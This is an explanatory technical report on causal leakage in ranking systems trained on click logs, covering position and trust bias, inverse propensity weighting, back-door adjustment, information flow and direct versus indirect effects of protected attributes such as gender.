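# Causal leakage in ranking systems: how a sensitive variable reaches the scores, and what click logs can reveal about it

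## Ranking from click logs, and the causal concepts needed

A ranking system puts items in order, such as web pages for a query, products for a shopper or job candidates for a recruiter. Traditionally, operators train one by paying experts to judge how well each item answers each query. Clicks are far cheaper and come from the system's own users, so many operators train on click logs instead. But people click for reasons other than an item's merit, and a model trained on their clicks can learn the effects of those reasons too.

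A *sensitive variable* is one whose influence on the ranking score is unwanted. It may be a protected attribute, such as a person's gender or race, or a nuisance, such as an item's position on the page when a user clicked it. *Causal leakage* is, roughly, the part of that influence that would still appear in an experiment, as opposed to a correlation found only in the log. Operators would like to detect it without an experiment, because experiments on live rankings are costly and can make the results worse for users. Whether they can do so depends on what the log contains and on assumptions about what causes what.

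### What a click log contains

The simplest click log, as Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) describe it in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, contains the queries, the ranking the system presented for each query, and a one or a zero for each ranked item to show whether it was clicked. Logs usually also include item features, such as the text of a page or a measure of how well it matches the query. The system that produced the logged rankings is called the *logging policy*, and the log reflects how it ranked items as much as what users chose to click.

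Baidu-ULTR, from the Chinese search engine Baidu, is one of the richest public click logs. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) reports that it covers more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022. The log includes the queries, the titles and abstracts of the results (encoded in a private vocabulary), each result's position and on-screen height, the clicks, and the time users spent on the pages they opened. In a cleaned sample, the average session had about eight documents and 0.69 clicks, and more than half of sessions had no clicks.

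Other public logs contain less information. *CLAX* (2025), a paper on software for fitting click models, uses a Yandex log alongside Baidu's. The Yandex log has 146 million sessions, but it has only identifiers for queries and documents, with no features. The log that AOL released in 2006 has queries and the pages people clicked, but not the results they didn't click. *A Large-Scale Web Search Dataset for Federated Online Learning to Rank* (2025) therefore had to reconstruct the result lists before anyone could train a ranker on them.

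Even the rich logs don't record *relevance*, whether the item answers the user's need, or *examination*, whether the user looked at it. Baidu-ULTR has expert relevance labels for 397,572 query-document pairs, but they form a separate test set, and only about 13% of its queries appear in the click data that Hager and colleagues trained on. Examination differs from *exposure*, which means only that the system showed the item, but researchers use these terms loosely, and some papers use one variable for both. Baidu recorded whether a document scrolled off the screen, but not whether anybody read it. A missing click could therefore mean that the user read the item and rejected it, or that they never looked at it.

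### Position, trust and selection bias

*Position bias* arises because people look at the top of a list more than at the bottom. The same recipe will collect more clicks at rank 1 than at rank 8 although nobody has changed a word of it. In the position-based click model, which Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) restate in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, the chance of a click is a product of two factors:

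P(click | query, item, position k) = θₖ × r

Here θₖ, the *examination propensity*, is the probability that a user examines position k, and r is the probability that a user who examines this item finds it attractive for this query. The propensity depends only on the position, and r does not depend on the position.

*Trust bias* affects whether users click a result after they have looked at it. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) describes users who assume a top result is relevant because the system put it there, even when the text on the screen suggests otherwise. For example, someone searching for medical information might click a poor first result because they assume the search engine knows best. Trust bias therefore adds undeserved clicks to bad items, unlike position bias, which causes good items to miss clicks.

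*Selection bias* arises when a ranking system never shows some items to users. If a page has room for ten results, the eleventh gets no clicks, however good it is. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this from position bias by the probability that a user sees the item, which is small for a low-ranked item on the page and zero for an item below the cutoff.

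The standard remedy for position bias is *inverse propensity weighting*. Count each click in inverse proportion to the chance that the user examined the position where it happened:

estimate of r = (1/N) × Σₖ Mₖ / θₖ

N is the number of times the system showed the item for the query, and Mₖ is the number of clicks the item got at position k. If an item appears 100 times at a position that a quarter of users examine and gets 10 clicks, those clicks count as 10 / 0.25 = 40, and the estimate is 40 / 100 = 0.4. This method works because the expected number of clicks at position k is the number of displays there times θₖ times r, so dividing by θₖ leaves the number of displays times r.

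Vardasbi and colleagues list three conditions for the guarantee: the click model must be correct, the propensities must be known, and every propensity must be greater than zero. Selection bias violates the third condition, because an item with zero propensity has no clicks to reweight, and computing its weight would mean dividing by zero.

Trust bias makes users more likely to click an irrelevant result when it is ranked higher. Suppose users who examine an irrelevant result click it 30% of the time at the top and 10% of the time below, but click a relevant one 50% of the time in both places. Inverse propensity weighting divides clicks at the top position by a single number, and no number can reduce 0.3 to 0.1 while leaving 0.5 unchanged. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no inverse propensity estimator can remove trust bias, except in trivial cases. In addition to dividing, their estimator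 subtracts a penalty each time a result is shown at a position where users often click irrelevant results.

The cleanest way to measure the propensities is to shuffle the results. If the system orders results at random, every position has the same average relevance, so differences in click rate between positions can only come from how often users examine them. Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018) give a short proof in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, but they also object that shuffling shows bad results to real users. The alternative is to estimate propensities and relevance together from ordinary logs. Two-tower models, which Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) analyse in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, do this with one network for relevance and one for bias. With this approach, it matters how the logging policy ranked the results, and explaining why requires some causal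 concepts.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one per variable. Each equation gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of background factors that the model leaves unexplained. For example, Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, models the effect of a disease x on a symptom y as y = βx + u, where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. An arrow from disease to symptom shows the direction of causation. Solving the equation for x is valid algebra, but the result is not a structural equation, because the symptom does not cause the disease.

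The arrows together form the *causal graph*. Its assumptions are in the missing arrows, because leaving out an arrow means assuming there is no influence, while including one only allows for an influence whose size must be estimated from the data.

For ranking, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2023) set out the usual graph in *Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking*. It has two branches that start at the same place and meet at the click:

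- features → logging score → position → examination → click
- features → relevance → click

An item's features determine both its relevance and the score that the logging policy gives it. The score sets the item's position, the position affects whether the user examines the item, and examination and relevance together produce the click. Luo and colleagues simplify by leaving out competing items' scores, which also affect an item's rank.

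A *mediator* lies on the path from cause to effect. In the graph, examination is a mediator between position and click. A *confounder* is a common cause that makes two variables move together whether or not one affects the other. The features confound position and click, because good features both move an item up the page and make users more likely to click it.

A *collider* is a common effect, such as a click, which is caused by both examination and relevance. Unlike a confounder, a collider creates an association between its causes only when it is held fixed. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin tosses. Once you learn that at least one coin came up tails, the outcomes become dependent, because a head on one now guarantees a tail on the other. The same happens among unclicked items at a given position. Items the user examined but did not click are less likely to be relevant than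 items the user never saw, so examination and relevance, which were independent at that position, are correlated among these items.

An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. It replaces the equation for X in the model with the constant x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. In the graph, it removes every arrow into X. For example, do(position = top) means putting items at the top regardless of their scores. Filtering the log for items at the top is a different operation, because the logging policy put those items there based on factors such as their scores.

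### The back-door criterion and the adjustment formula

When can a log stand in for the intervention? The best-known answer is the *back-door criterion*, which Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) explain in *The Effects of Interventions*. To find the effect of X on Y, look for a set of variables U that meets two conditions:

- No member of U is a descendant of X, that is, something X causes directly or through other variables.
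- U blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. These are the back-door paths, and they carry association without carrying any effect of X.

Holding fixed a mediator or a common cause on a path blocks that path. A collider on a path blocks it by default, but stops blocking it if we hold fixed the collider or anything it causes.

If U passes both tests, the *adjustment formula* gives the effect from logged quantities alone:

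P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u)

Ordinary conditioning differs only in the last factor, where it uses P(u | x), the distribution of u among cases where x occurred. The formula instead uses the distribution of u in the whole population. This substitution is valid because intervening on x doesn't change how common each u is or how Y responds to a given x and u.

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through an example with a drug and 700 patients. Among men, 93% recover with the drug and 87% without it; among women, 73% and 69% do. The drug helps both groups but appears harmful in the pooled table, because most of the patients who took it were women, and women recover less often. Weighting each group's recovery rates by its share of all patients gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without, a gain of five points.

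Adjusting for another variable can make an estimate wrong. If the third variable is blood pressure after treatment, the drug works partly through it, so adjusting for it removes part of the effect being estimated. Similarly, in the graph above, position affects clicks only through examination, so estimating the effect of position while holding examination fixed would give zero.

### A worked example: 6.6 against 2

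In this example, a list has a top half and a bottom half, and half of all items are relevant. The logging policy puts a relevant item on top with probability 0.9 and an irrelevant one with probability 0.1. Users examine items on top with probability 0.8 and items below with probability 0.4. When they examine an item, they click it with probability 0.5 if it is relevant and 0.1 if it is not. The true effect of position is therefore a factor of 2 (0.8/0.4). Can an analyst recover this factor from the clicks?

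| | Top | Below |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate, relevant items | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Click rate, irrelevant items | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Share of relevant items there | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Raw click rate | 0.368 | 0.056 |
| Adjusted click rate | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The raw click rate on top is 0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.368. Below, it is 0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.056. The ratio is 6.6, more than three times the true ratio, because the items on top are mostly relevant and those below are mostly irrelevant. The adjustment formula weights relevant and irrelevant items by their share of the whole population, one half each, in both places. That gives 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.24 on top and 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12 below. The adjusted ratio is 2, the true value, and the adjusted rates are the click rates that a random shuffle would have produced.

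The error matters because the estimated ratio is then used to correct the clicks. Relevant items here are truly five times as attractive as irrelevant ones, 0.5 against 0.1. With no correction for position, the average click rates are 0.38 for relevant items and 0.044 for irrelevant ones. That ratio of 8.6 exaggerates the gap already reflected in the logging policy's ranking. Weighting the clicks by inverse propensity, with the raw figure of 6.6 as the ratio between the two propensities, lowers the result to about 2, because it gives far too much weight to clicks from the lower ranks, where most of the irrelevant items are. With the correct propensities, the result is 5. A bad correction can therefore be as far off as no correction, but in the opposite direction. Luo and colleagues call this mistake *propensity overestimation* and expect it to grow as the logging policy gets better at putting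 relevant items on top.

The example adjusts for relevance, which click logs do not contain. An analyst can instead adjust for the features, or for the logging score if it was logged. Either adjustment blocks the back-door path, which runs from position back through the logging score to the features, and then through relevance to the click. Under the graph's assumptions, every valid back-door set gives the same answer, so an analyst who has both the features and the score can compare the two results as a partial check on the graph.

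If the policy also used a signal missing from the log, such as an editor's private list of good sites, the path stays open and we can't detect this from the clicks. It also matters that the policy was imperfect. If it had put every relevant item on top, the log would have no relevant items lower down, and we could only guess at the 0.20 in the table.

### The same reasoning for protected attributes

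The graph changes when the sensitive variable is a job candidate's gender instead of position, but we read it by the same rules. Gender may affect a candidate's career history, which affects the features and so the score. It may also directly affect which candidates recruiters click. One of the first examples Pearl gives of a causal question is whether data can prove an employer guilty of hiring discrimination. Nobody can answer that from the data without some knowledge of how the data came about.

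The logging score affects position, so most of the work in estimating position's effect is closing back-door paths. In the simplest graph nothing causes gender, so there are no back-door paths to close when estimating its effect, and the hard part is deciding how to treat mediators such as a career break.

The way a log is collected can also condition on a collider. If gender and skill both affect who applies for a job, a log of only applicants holds a common effect of the two fixed. Gender and skill may then be correlated in the log even if neither influences the other.

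### Measuring dependence in bits

Many of the methods for finding or reducing leakage need a single number for how strongly two variables depend on each other. The usual choice is *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. The result is zero when A and B are independent and positive otherwise. It is measured in bits if the logarithm has base 2 and in nats if the logarithm is natural. Unlike a correlation coefficient, the result also reflects nonlinear dependence.

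*Conditional mutual information* is the dependence that remains, on average, once the value of a third variable is known:

I(A; B | C) = Σ p(a, b, c) log [ p(a, b | c) / (p(a | c) p(b | c)) ]

In the worked example, the mutual information between position and relevance is 0.53 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit for two yes-or-no variables. Examination and relevance share about 0.08 bits. Users look at relevant items 76% of the time and irrelevant items 44% of the time, because the policy more often put relevant items where people look. Given the position, examination and relevance share exactly zero bits, because only position affects which items users look at in this example.

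*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses the conditional mutual information I(E; X | K), where E is exposure, X is the features and other context, and K is position. The paper writes it as the average divergence between the probability of exposure given both context and position and the probability given position alone. It is zero when exposure depends only on position.

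These numbers are all symmetric and come from the joint distribution of the variables. The mutual information between position and relevance would still be 0.53 bits if a place at the top somehow made items relevant. Pearl classifies anything that can be defined from the joint distribution alone as associational rather than causal. This includes conditional mutual information, however many variables one conditions on.

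## Defining causal leakage: what intervention adds to correlation

Before a ranking model scores an item, it turns the item's features into an internal vector called a *representation*. *Observational leakage* is the number of bits this representation shares with the sensitive variable. Computing it requires only a log, but it can be large when the sensitive variable has no influence and zero when the influence is strong.

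In the earlier list example, the logging policy puts most relevant items in the top half. If a model has learned relevance perfectly, so that its representation of each item equals the item's relevance, the representation shares 0.53 bits with position, just as relevance does. But position has no influence on the representation, since shuffling the list would leave every item's representation unchanged. To reduce the 0.53 bits to zero, a developer would have to train the model to discard all its information about relevance.

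### Information flow

The best-known causal counterpart of mutual information is *information flow*. Ay and Polani (2006) introduced it in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, which appeared in a journal in 2008. They compare the idea to tracing a river with dye: add something that could not have come from anywhere else, and see where it turns up. The flow from B to Z is

I(B → Z) = Σ_b p(b) Σ_z p(z | do(b)) log [ p(z | do(b)) / Σ_b′ p(b′) p(z | do(b′)) ]

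This is the mutual information between B and Z in an experiment where B is set at random. The experimenter draws a value of B with the same frequency as in the log, but independently of whatever normally determines it, then sets B to that value, records Z, and repeats. The logarithm compares the distribution of Z for one setting of B with the denominator, which is the distribution of Z over the whole experiment.

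The general formula also holds a set of other variables S fixed by intervention:

I(B → Z | do(S)) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_b p(b | do(s)) Σ_z p(z | do(b), do(s)) log [ p(z | do(b), do(s)) / Σ_b′ p(b′ | do(s)) p(z | do(b′), do(s)) ]

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) notes that deleting every "do" from the first formula gives ordinary mutual information. Unlike mutual information, flow has a direction. Ay and Polani prove that if the flow from B to Z with S fixed is positive, the causal graph must contain a path of arrows from B to Z that avoids S.

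In the list example, the flow from position to relevance is zero, although their mutual information is 0.53 bits. Position does influence clicks, but less than the logged dependence would imply. The raw click rates, 0.368 on top and 0.056 below, give a mutual information of 0.115 bits, while the rates under a random shuffle, 0.24 and 0.12, give a flow of 0.018 bits. Shuffling removes more than four fifths of the logged dependence because the logging policy no longer determines which items go on top.

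### Two cases with fair coins

Let U be a fair coin, and let B and Z both copy it. Anyone who sees B knows Z, so their mutual information is 1 bit. If we instead set B by hand, Z still copies U, so it is heads half the time whatever value we choose for B. The fraction inside the logarithm is then 0.5/0.5, whose logarithm is 0, so the flow from B to Z is 0. Ay and Polani include this case among their examples.

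In the second case, B and U are independent fair coins, coded as 0 or 1, and Z = B xor U, so Z is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Knowing B alone doesn't help predict Z, so the mutual information is 0. Setting B alone still leaves Z at 1 half the time, so the flow is also 0. But if we first fix U at 0, Z equals B, and if we fix U at 1, Z is the opposite of B. Either way, B determines Z, so I(B → Z | do(U)) is 1 bit.

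Something similar could happen in a hiring system if the ranker favoured men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, by the same amount and for equally many jobs. A candidate's gender would affect every individual ranking, but its average effect on the score across all jobs would be zero. A leakage figure of zero therefore means little unless we know which variables the analyst held fixed. Holding a variable fixed can also lower the flow if it lies on the path from B to Z.

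### Other causal measures

The xor case is one reason why Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012) reject information flow in *Quantifying causal influences*. Without the arrow from B to Z we could not explain how Z behaves, so they want a measure that never gives such an arrow a strength of zero. Their *causal strength* cuts the arrow and feeds the loose end with random values of B, drawn independently of everything else. It then measures how far this moves the joint distribution. With U standing for the other direct causes of Z, the strength is

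Σ p(b, u, z) log [ p(z | b, u) / Σ_b′ p(z | b′, u) p(b′) ]

For the xor coins this gives 1 bit without fixing U. For the two copies the strength is 0 because there is no arrow to cut. Janzing and colleagues compare cutting an arrow to handing out a fixed supply of vaccine at random, regardless of who asked for it. However, the measure describes particular arrows, and B may influence a distant variable along several paths.

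Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, build on entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. They define *causal information gain* as the entropy of Z in the undisturbed system minus its average entropy after someone sets B. In their example of an ice-cream shop, the mutual information between sales and the number of people wearing shorts is 0.56 bits, compared with 0.41 bits between sales and advertising. An owner who relied on mutual information would try to sell more ice cream by getting people into shorts. The causal information gain for shorts is zero because hot weather causes both the shorts and the sales, and wearing shorts doesn't affect sales.

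Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) prove in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* that this gain can be negative. For example, if B copies a fair coin U and Z = B xor U, then Z is always 0, with no uncertainty. Setting B by hand breaks its link with U and makes Z a fair coin, so the gain is −1 bit. In the list example, the gain from setting position is 0.083 bits, but most of this comes from a drop in the overall click rate, from 21.2% to 18%, when random positions replace the policy's choices. Flow is a better measure of leakage because it compares outcomes only within the experiment.

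Two further proposals address narrower complaints. In *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) separate the information that arises at a variable from the information it inherits from its causes. For example, if train B is late only because it waited for train A, none of the delay is B's own contribution. In *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*, Ay (2020) objects that an intervention disturbs the system, so the result may not describe the undisturbed system. He adds that information flow need not obey the chain rule, which splits ordinary mutual information into parts that sum to the whole. His alternative uses no interventions, but it requires knowing which differences between inputs affect the output.

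### Disentanglement in ranking

Gong and colleagues take up these ideas for models trained on clicks. They object that earlier methods reduce dependence in the logged data without ensuring independence under intervention. Their framework has four parts:

- Bias sources are upstream factors such as the logging policy and the user interface.
- Bias channels are the nodes through which those sources reach the click, such as exposure and trust. B stands for any one of them.
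- Z is the learned representation, a function of the features X and the model's parameters θ.
- W is a set of variables that the analyst can control.

The representation Z is *disentangled* from bias if I(B; Z | do(W)) = 0 for every bias channel B. Roughly, once we fix W by intervention, no information about the bias channels can reach the representation.

The motivation comes from the causal graph, in which the features and the logging policy can affect a click only through the item's relevance or through a named channel. For example, a policy that favours old pages gets them more clicks by placing them higher, where more people see them. It is therefore enough to examine a few channels instead of trying to list every way a policy might be unfair, which would be hopeless. The graph also makes it possible to compare the log with an ideal in which only one channel behaves differently, such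 as one where the system shows every item. Gong and colleagues build risk bounds and a training penalty on this structure.

The approach usefully treats trust as a separate channel instead of folding it into a single examination probability, but it assumes that the list of channels is complete. If eye-catching thumbnails also attract clicks and the graph has no node for them, they could distort the scores even when every named channel passes the test.

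The paper also uses Z inconsistently, to mean the bias sources, the representation, or a quantity such as the click that enters the training loss. Disentanglement makes sense only for the representation. If clicks, for example, shared no information with examination, people would click results they had never looked at as often as those they had.

### Testing the adjustment identity

To compute the quantity from a log, Gong and colleagues give an identity. If a back-door set U blocks the open paths from B to Z once W is fixed, then, they state,

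I(B; Z | do(W)) = I(B; Z, U | W) − I(B; U | W)

This would be very convenient if true, because the right side contains no interventions. The tests that follow are original to this report.

The chain rule for mutual information gives I(B; Z, U | W) = I(B; U | W) + I(B; Z | U, W). Subtracting I(B; U | W) leaves I(B; Z | U, W), so the right side is ordinary conditional mutual information.

The left side has two possible readings. In the notation of Simoes and colleagues, I(B; Z | do(W)) means that we intervene on W and only observe B and Z, so any common cause of B and Z outside W can still make them dependent. The other reading, closer to the paper's stated aim, is the flow from B to Z. We check both readings in the table, with W empty. U is a valid back-door set in every row, and all values are in bits.

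| Case | Left side as written | Left side read as flow | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and Z both copy U | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z = B xor U | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B copies U, and Z copies B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B is position, Z is the click, U is relevance | 0.115 | 0.018 | 0.007 |

As written, the identity fails in all four rows. Read as a statement about flow, it survives the first and fails the other three.

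Janzing and colleagues prove that conditional mutual information understates the strength of an arrow when the causes are closely related, and the third row is an example. There, B controls Z completely, but once we know U we already know B, so B adds no information about Z.

The first and third rows also produce identical logs, in which three coins always agree. The flow is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so no formula that uses only the logged distribution and U could be right for both. This is partly because the log never contains a case where B and U differ. But the identity still fails when the copy is slightly noisy. If B copies U with a 1% error rate and Z still copies B, every combination of B and U occurs and the flow is still 1 bit, but the right side of the identity is 0.08 bits.

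The underlying mistake is the order of the steps. Back-door adjustment averages probabilities over U before we measure information, while the right side of the identity measures information within each value of U and then averages. The two orders usually give different answers because information is not a linear function of probability. In the xor case, B determines Z within each value of U, but the two patterns cancel when we average the probabilities first. The right side also weights each value of B by its frequency within each value of U, while the experiment uses the same frequencies for every value of U.

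Interventional and correlational measures can give the same value in particular graphs. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) proves that flow equals conditional mutual information in the graph it uses, but the equality needs a separate proof for any other graph.

### Adjusting first, then measuring

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) describe the correct method in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*. The first step is to use the adjustment formula to find p(z | do(b)), the distribution of Z when someone sets B. The second is to put these probabilities into the formula for information flow. For position and clicks, the first step gives the shuffled click rates, and the second gives a flow of 0.018 bits. The identity would have given 0.007 bits, less than half the true figure.

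If we also want to hold W fixed, the flow formula needs the distribution of B when we set W and the distribution of Z when we set both W and B. Each may need its own back-door set. In their study of cellular automata, grids of cells that update by fixed rules, Lizier and Prokopenko use a larger set for the second distribution than for the first. They also warn that the log must contain all the relevant combinations of values. The example of the two coins that copy U doesn't meet this condition.

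When a variable needed for adjustment is missing from the log, Gong and colleagues report observational leakage with a range for the possible error and make no claim about interventions. The coin cases show that the same caution is needed even when U is in the log, if their identity is the only calculation used.

### Influence through training

Even with a correct formula for flow, a second difficulty remains. This argument is again original analysis. An *impression* is one occasion on which the system shows an item to a user. In a single impression, the model has already computed the item's representation from the item's features and the model's existing parameters. Making the user look at the item changes neither the features nor the parameters, so the representation stays the same.

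The flow from examination to the representation within an impression is therefore zero for every such model, so a test based on this flow would pass even the worst model, one trained on raw clicks with no correction. The observational test fails in the opposite direction. It would reject a perfect model, because a representation that equals relevance shares about 0.08 bits with examination in the list example.

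Fixing position by intervention, as do(W) allows, doesn't help. If examination depends only on position, once we fix the position, examination is independent of the features and of anything computed from them, so every model passes again. If examination also depends on some of the features, as it does in Gong and colleagues' simulator, a model can fail simply because it retains those features, even if they are good evidence of relevance.

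The influence we are looking for takes a longer path:

logged positions → examination → clicks → training → parameters → representations and scores of later items

To measure leakage, we have to intervene near the start of this path and retrain the model. Suppose two recipes are equally relevant, and the logging policy always showed the first in the top half of the list and the second in the bottom half. A simple ranker scores each recipe by its click rate. With the figures from the example, and enough data to ignore chance, the first recipe scores 0.40 and the second 0.20. If we produce a new log with the two positions swapped and retrain the ranker, the scores swap too. Neither recipe has changed, so the whole difference in scores is leakage from position.

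A ranker that weights clicks by the correct inverse propensities divides clicks in the top position by 0.8 and clicks in the lower position by 0.4. Both recipes then score 0.5, whichever log we use. This test distinguishes the two rankers, while the test within a single impression gave both a zero.

For a nuisance variable such as position, causal leakage is the change in a fixed item's score when we change how the log assigns positions and retrain the model, keeping the rest of the training procedure the same. Neural networks trained twice on the same log can differ because their starting values are random, so the comparison should average over several runs for each log.

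We can also express the result in bits by tossing a fair coin to decide which of the two logs to train on, and measuring the mutual information between the coin and the recipe's final score. Nothing influences the coin, so mutual information and flow are equal here. The click-rate ranker leaks 1 bit and the corrected one leaks none.

With limited data, information flow can be above zero bits even when the average score doesn't change. A corrected score based on 100 displays has a standard error of about 0.06 for a recipe shown on top and 0.10 for one shown below, because fewer people examine the lower one. The average score is the same under both logs, but the spread differs, and information flow counts any change in the distribution. An operator who cares only about systematic advantage should compare the averages.

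Leakage can also reinforce itself. If deployed, the click-rate ranker puts the first recipe back on top, and that recipe again gets more clicks in the next log. Gong and colleagues' online-style simulations include this loop by updating the logging policy after each round of training.

Unlike position, a job candidate's gender or another protected attribute can change the model's inputs, and so the representation, without changing the parameters. Gender can also act through training, if recruiters clicked on men more often and the model learned to favor them. Editing a candidate's inputs and rerunning the same model tests the first effect, but testing the second requires changing the clicks in the log and retraining.

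Retraining on a different log is easy with simulated users, because the analyst can show the same users the same items in new positions and generate their clicks again. A real log records only what users did when the items were in their original positions, so without an experiment the analyst has to use that log to estimate what they would have clicked in the new ones.

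## Separating direct from indirect leakage

A ranker may use a job candidate's gender from the application form. Gender may also affect the candidate's career history, which the ranker scores. *Direct leakage* is the influence on the score that remains when we hold chosen intermediate variables, such as career history, fixed. *Indirect leakage* is the influence that passes through those variables.

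The difference between direct and indirect influence matters in court. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, an American employment case from 1996, the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Pearl quotes the ruling in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) and points out that such disputes concern only the direct influence of sex or race on hiring, not how sex or race affects qualifications or how qualifications affect hiring.

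### Controlled and natural effects

Let S be the sensitive variable, M the mediators we have chosen and Y the score. We compare S = s with a reference value s*. Write Y_{s,m} for the score a candidate would get if we set S to s and M to m, and M_{s*} for the value the mediators would take if S were s*. The total effect and its possible parts are then:

- Total effect: TE = E[Y_s] − E[Y_{s*}]
- Controlled direct effect: CDE(m) = E[Y_{s,m}] − E[Y_{s*,m}]
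- Natural direct effect: NDE = E[Y_{s, M_{s*}}] − E[Y_{s*}]
- Natural indirect effect: NIE = E[Y_{s*, M_s}] − E[Y_{s*}]

The controlled direct effect fixes everyone's mediators at the same value m. The natural direct effect leaves each person's mediators at the values they would have had under s*. If s* is male and s is female, the natural direct effect is the change in men's hiring if employers treated men's applications as though women had sent them. The natural indirect effect is the change in men's hiring if men had women's qualifications but employers still treated them as men.

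Pearl shows how far these can diverge with a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only in combination with aspirin. The controlled direct effect of the drug is positive if we clamp aspirin at a normal dose. The natural direct effect is zero, because without the drug this patient takes no aspirin, and at that level the drug does nothing. The natural indirect effect is zero too, since aspirin alone doesn't help. Yet the total effect is a recovery. In general the parts do not sum to the total, and the exact relation involves the reverse change:

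TE(s* → s) = NDE(s* → s) − NIE(s → s*)

In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so there the direct and indirect parts do add up.

Clamping M isolates the direct effect because it closes every route through M and leaves the arrow from S to Y open. We can't isolate the indirect effect the same way, because the direct arrow has no variable on it to clamp, and clamping M would close the route we want to measure. The natural indirect effect avoids this problem by using S's old value for the direct arrow and its new value for the mediators.

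### Deleting the sensitive input

Suppose S and M both have variance 1, with

M = 0.8S + noise
score = 0.1S + 0.5M

Raising S by one unit while holding M fixed adds 0.1 to the score, which is the direct leakage. If M is not held fixed, the same increase in S also raises M by 0.8, which adds another 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the score, the indirect leakage. The total leakage is 0.5.

Deleting S from the inputs and refitting the model to the same target removes the direct leakage but leaves most of the total. M is correlated with S, so the new model uses M as a proxy for S, and the least-squares weight on M rises from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.58. Raising S by one unit now adds 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.464 to the score, which is 93% of the original total leakage.

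| Score | Direct | Indirect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1S + 0.5M (original) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.58M (S deleted, model refitted) | 0 | 0.464 | 0.464 |
| 0.5M (S deleted, old weight kept) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.5M − 0.4S (total removed) | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

If r is the correlation between S and M, refitting moves a share r² (here 64%) of the direct effect onto the indirect route. If M were a perfect proxy for S, all of the direct effect would move. When M is the only input left, raising its weight from 0.5 to 0.58 doesn't change the order. But if the score has another term, such as a skills test unrelated to S, the extra weight can change the order because M counts for more relative to that test.

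Pearl suggests using the natural indirect effect to predict what would happen if the law barred employers from asking about gender and they had no other sign of it. Here the prediction would be 0.4. That is correct if employers keep weighing everything else as before, but too low if they retrain a model.

To bring the total to zero in the last row of the table, the score has to use S directly, with the opposite sign. A developer who is not allowed to use gender at all cannot do this.

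### What each effect requires of the data

The controlled direct effect is the easiest to estimate. An experiment that sets both S and M measures it. For estimating it from a log, Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, require covariates C that account for all confounding between S and Y and between M and Y. If S does not affect those covariates,

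CDE(m) = Σ_c [E(Y | s, m, c) − E(Y | s*, m, c)] P(c)

They prefer this effect for audits because it rests on fewer untestable assumptions than the natural one. However, it can take a different value for each m, and averaging over m can hide effects that cancel, as with the ranker that favoured men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs. Maasch and colleagues therefore warn against treating a zero average as proof of no direct discrimination.

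Natural effects are harder to measure because they combine a person's score under one value of S with the same person's mediators under another. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with the observation that measuring them would require testing the same people twice, once under each condition. In rankings, we can run a scoring model twice on the same application, but we can't observe mediators outside the software, such as a person's career, under both values of S.

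Pearl fills the gap with an assumption. Within groups that share some covariates W, which neither S nor M may affect, the mediators a person would have under s* must be independent of the score they would get at any fixed S and M. This holds automatically if there are no hidden confounders and M includes every intermediate variable. If nothing confounds S and M either, the log alone gives both effects:

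NDE = Σ_m [E(Y | s, m) − E(Y | s*, m)] P(m | s*)
NIE = Σ_m E(Y | s*, m) [P(m | s) − P(m | s*)]

The natural direct effect is an average of controlled direct effects, weighted by how common each mediator value is in the reference group. The natural indirect effect is the change in average score when the reference group's scoring stays fixed but its mediator values are replaced with the other group's.

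### A path that no experiment can isolate

An employer may want a finer division. Suppose gender affects whether a candidate has a career break, and the break affects shortlisting in two ways:

- gender → career record → test result → shortlisting
- gender → career record → shortlisting

The employer accepts that a break can lower a test result, but does not want recruiters to react to the break itself. The influence along the path through the test is a *path-specific effect*. Pearl defines it by altering the model so that inputs arriving along arrows outside that path keep the values they would have had under s*, and then taking the total effect of S in the altered model.

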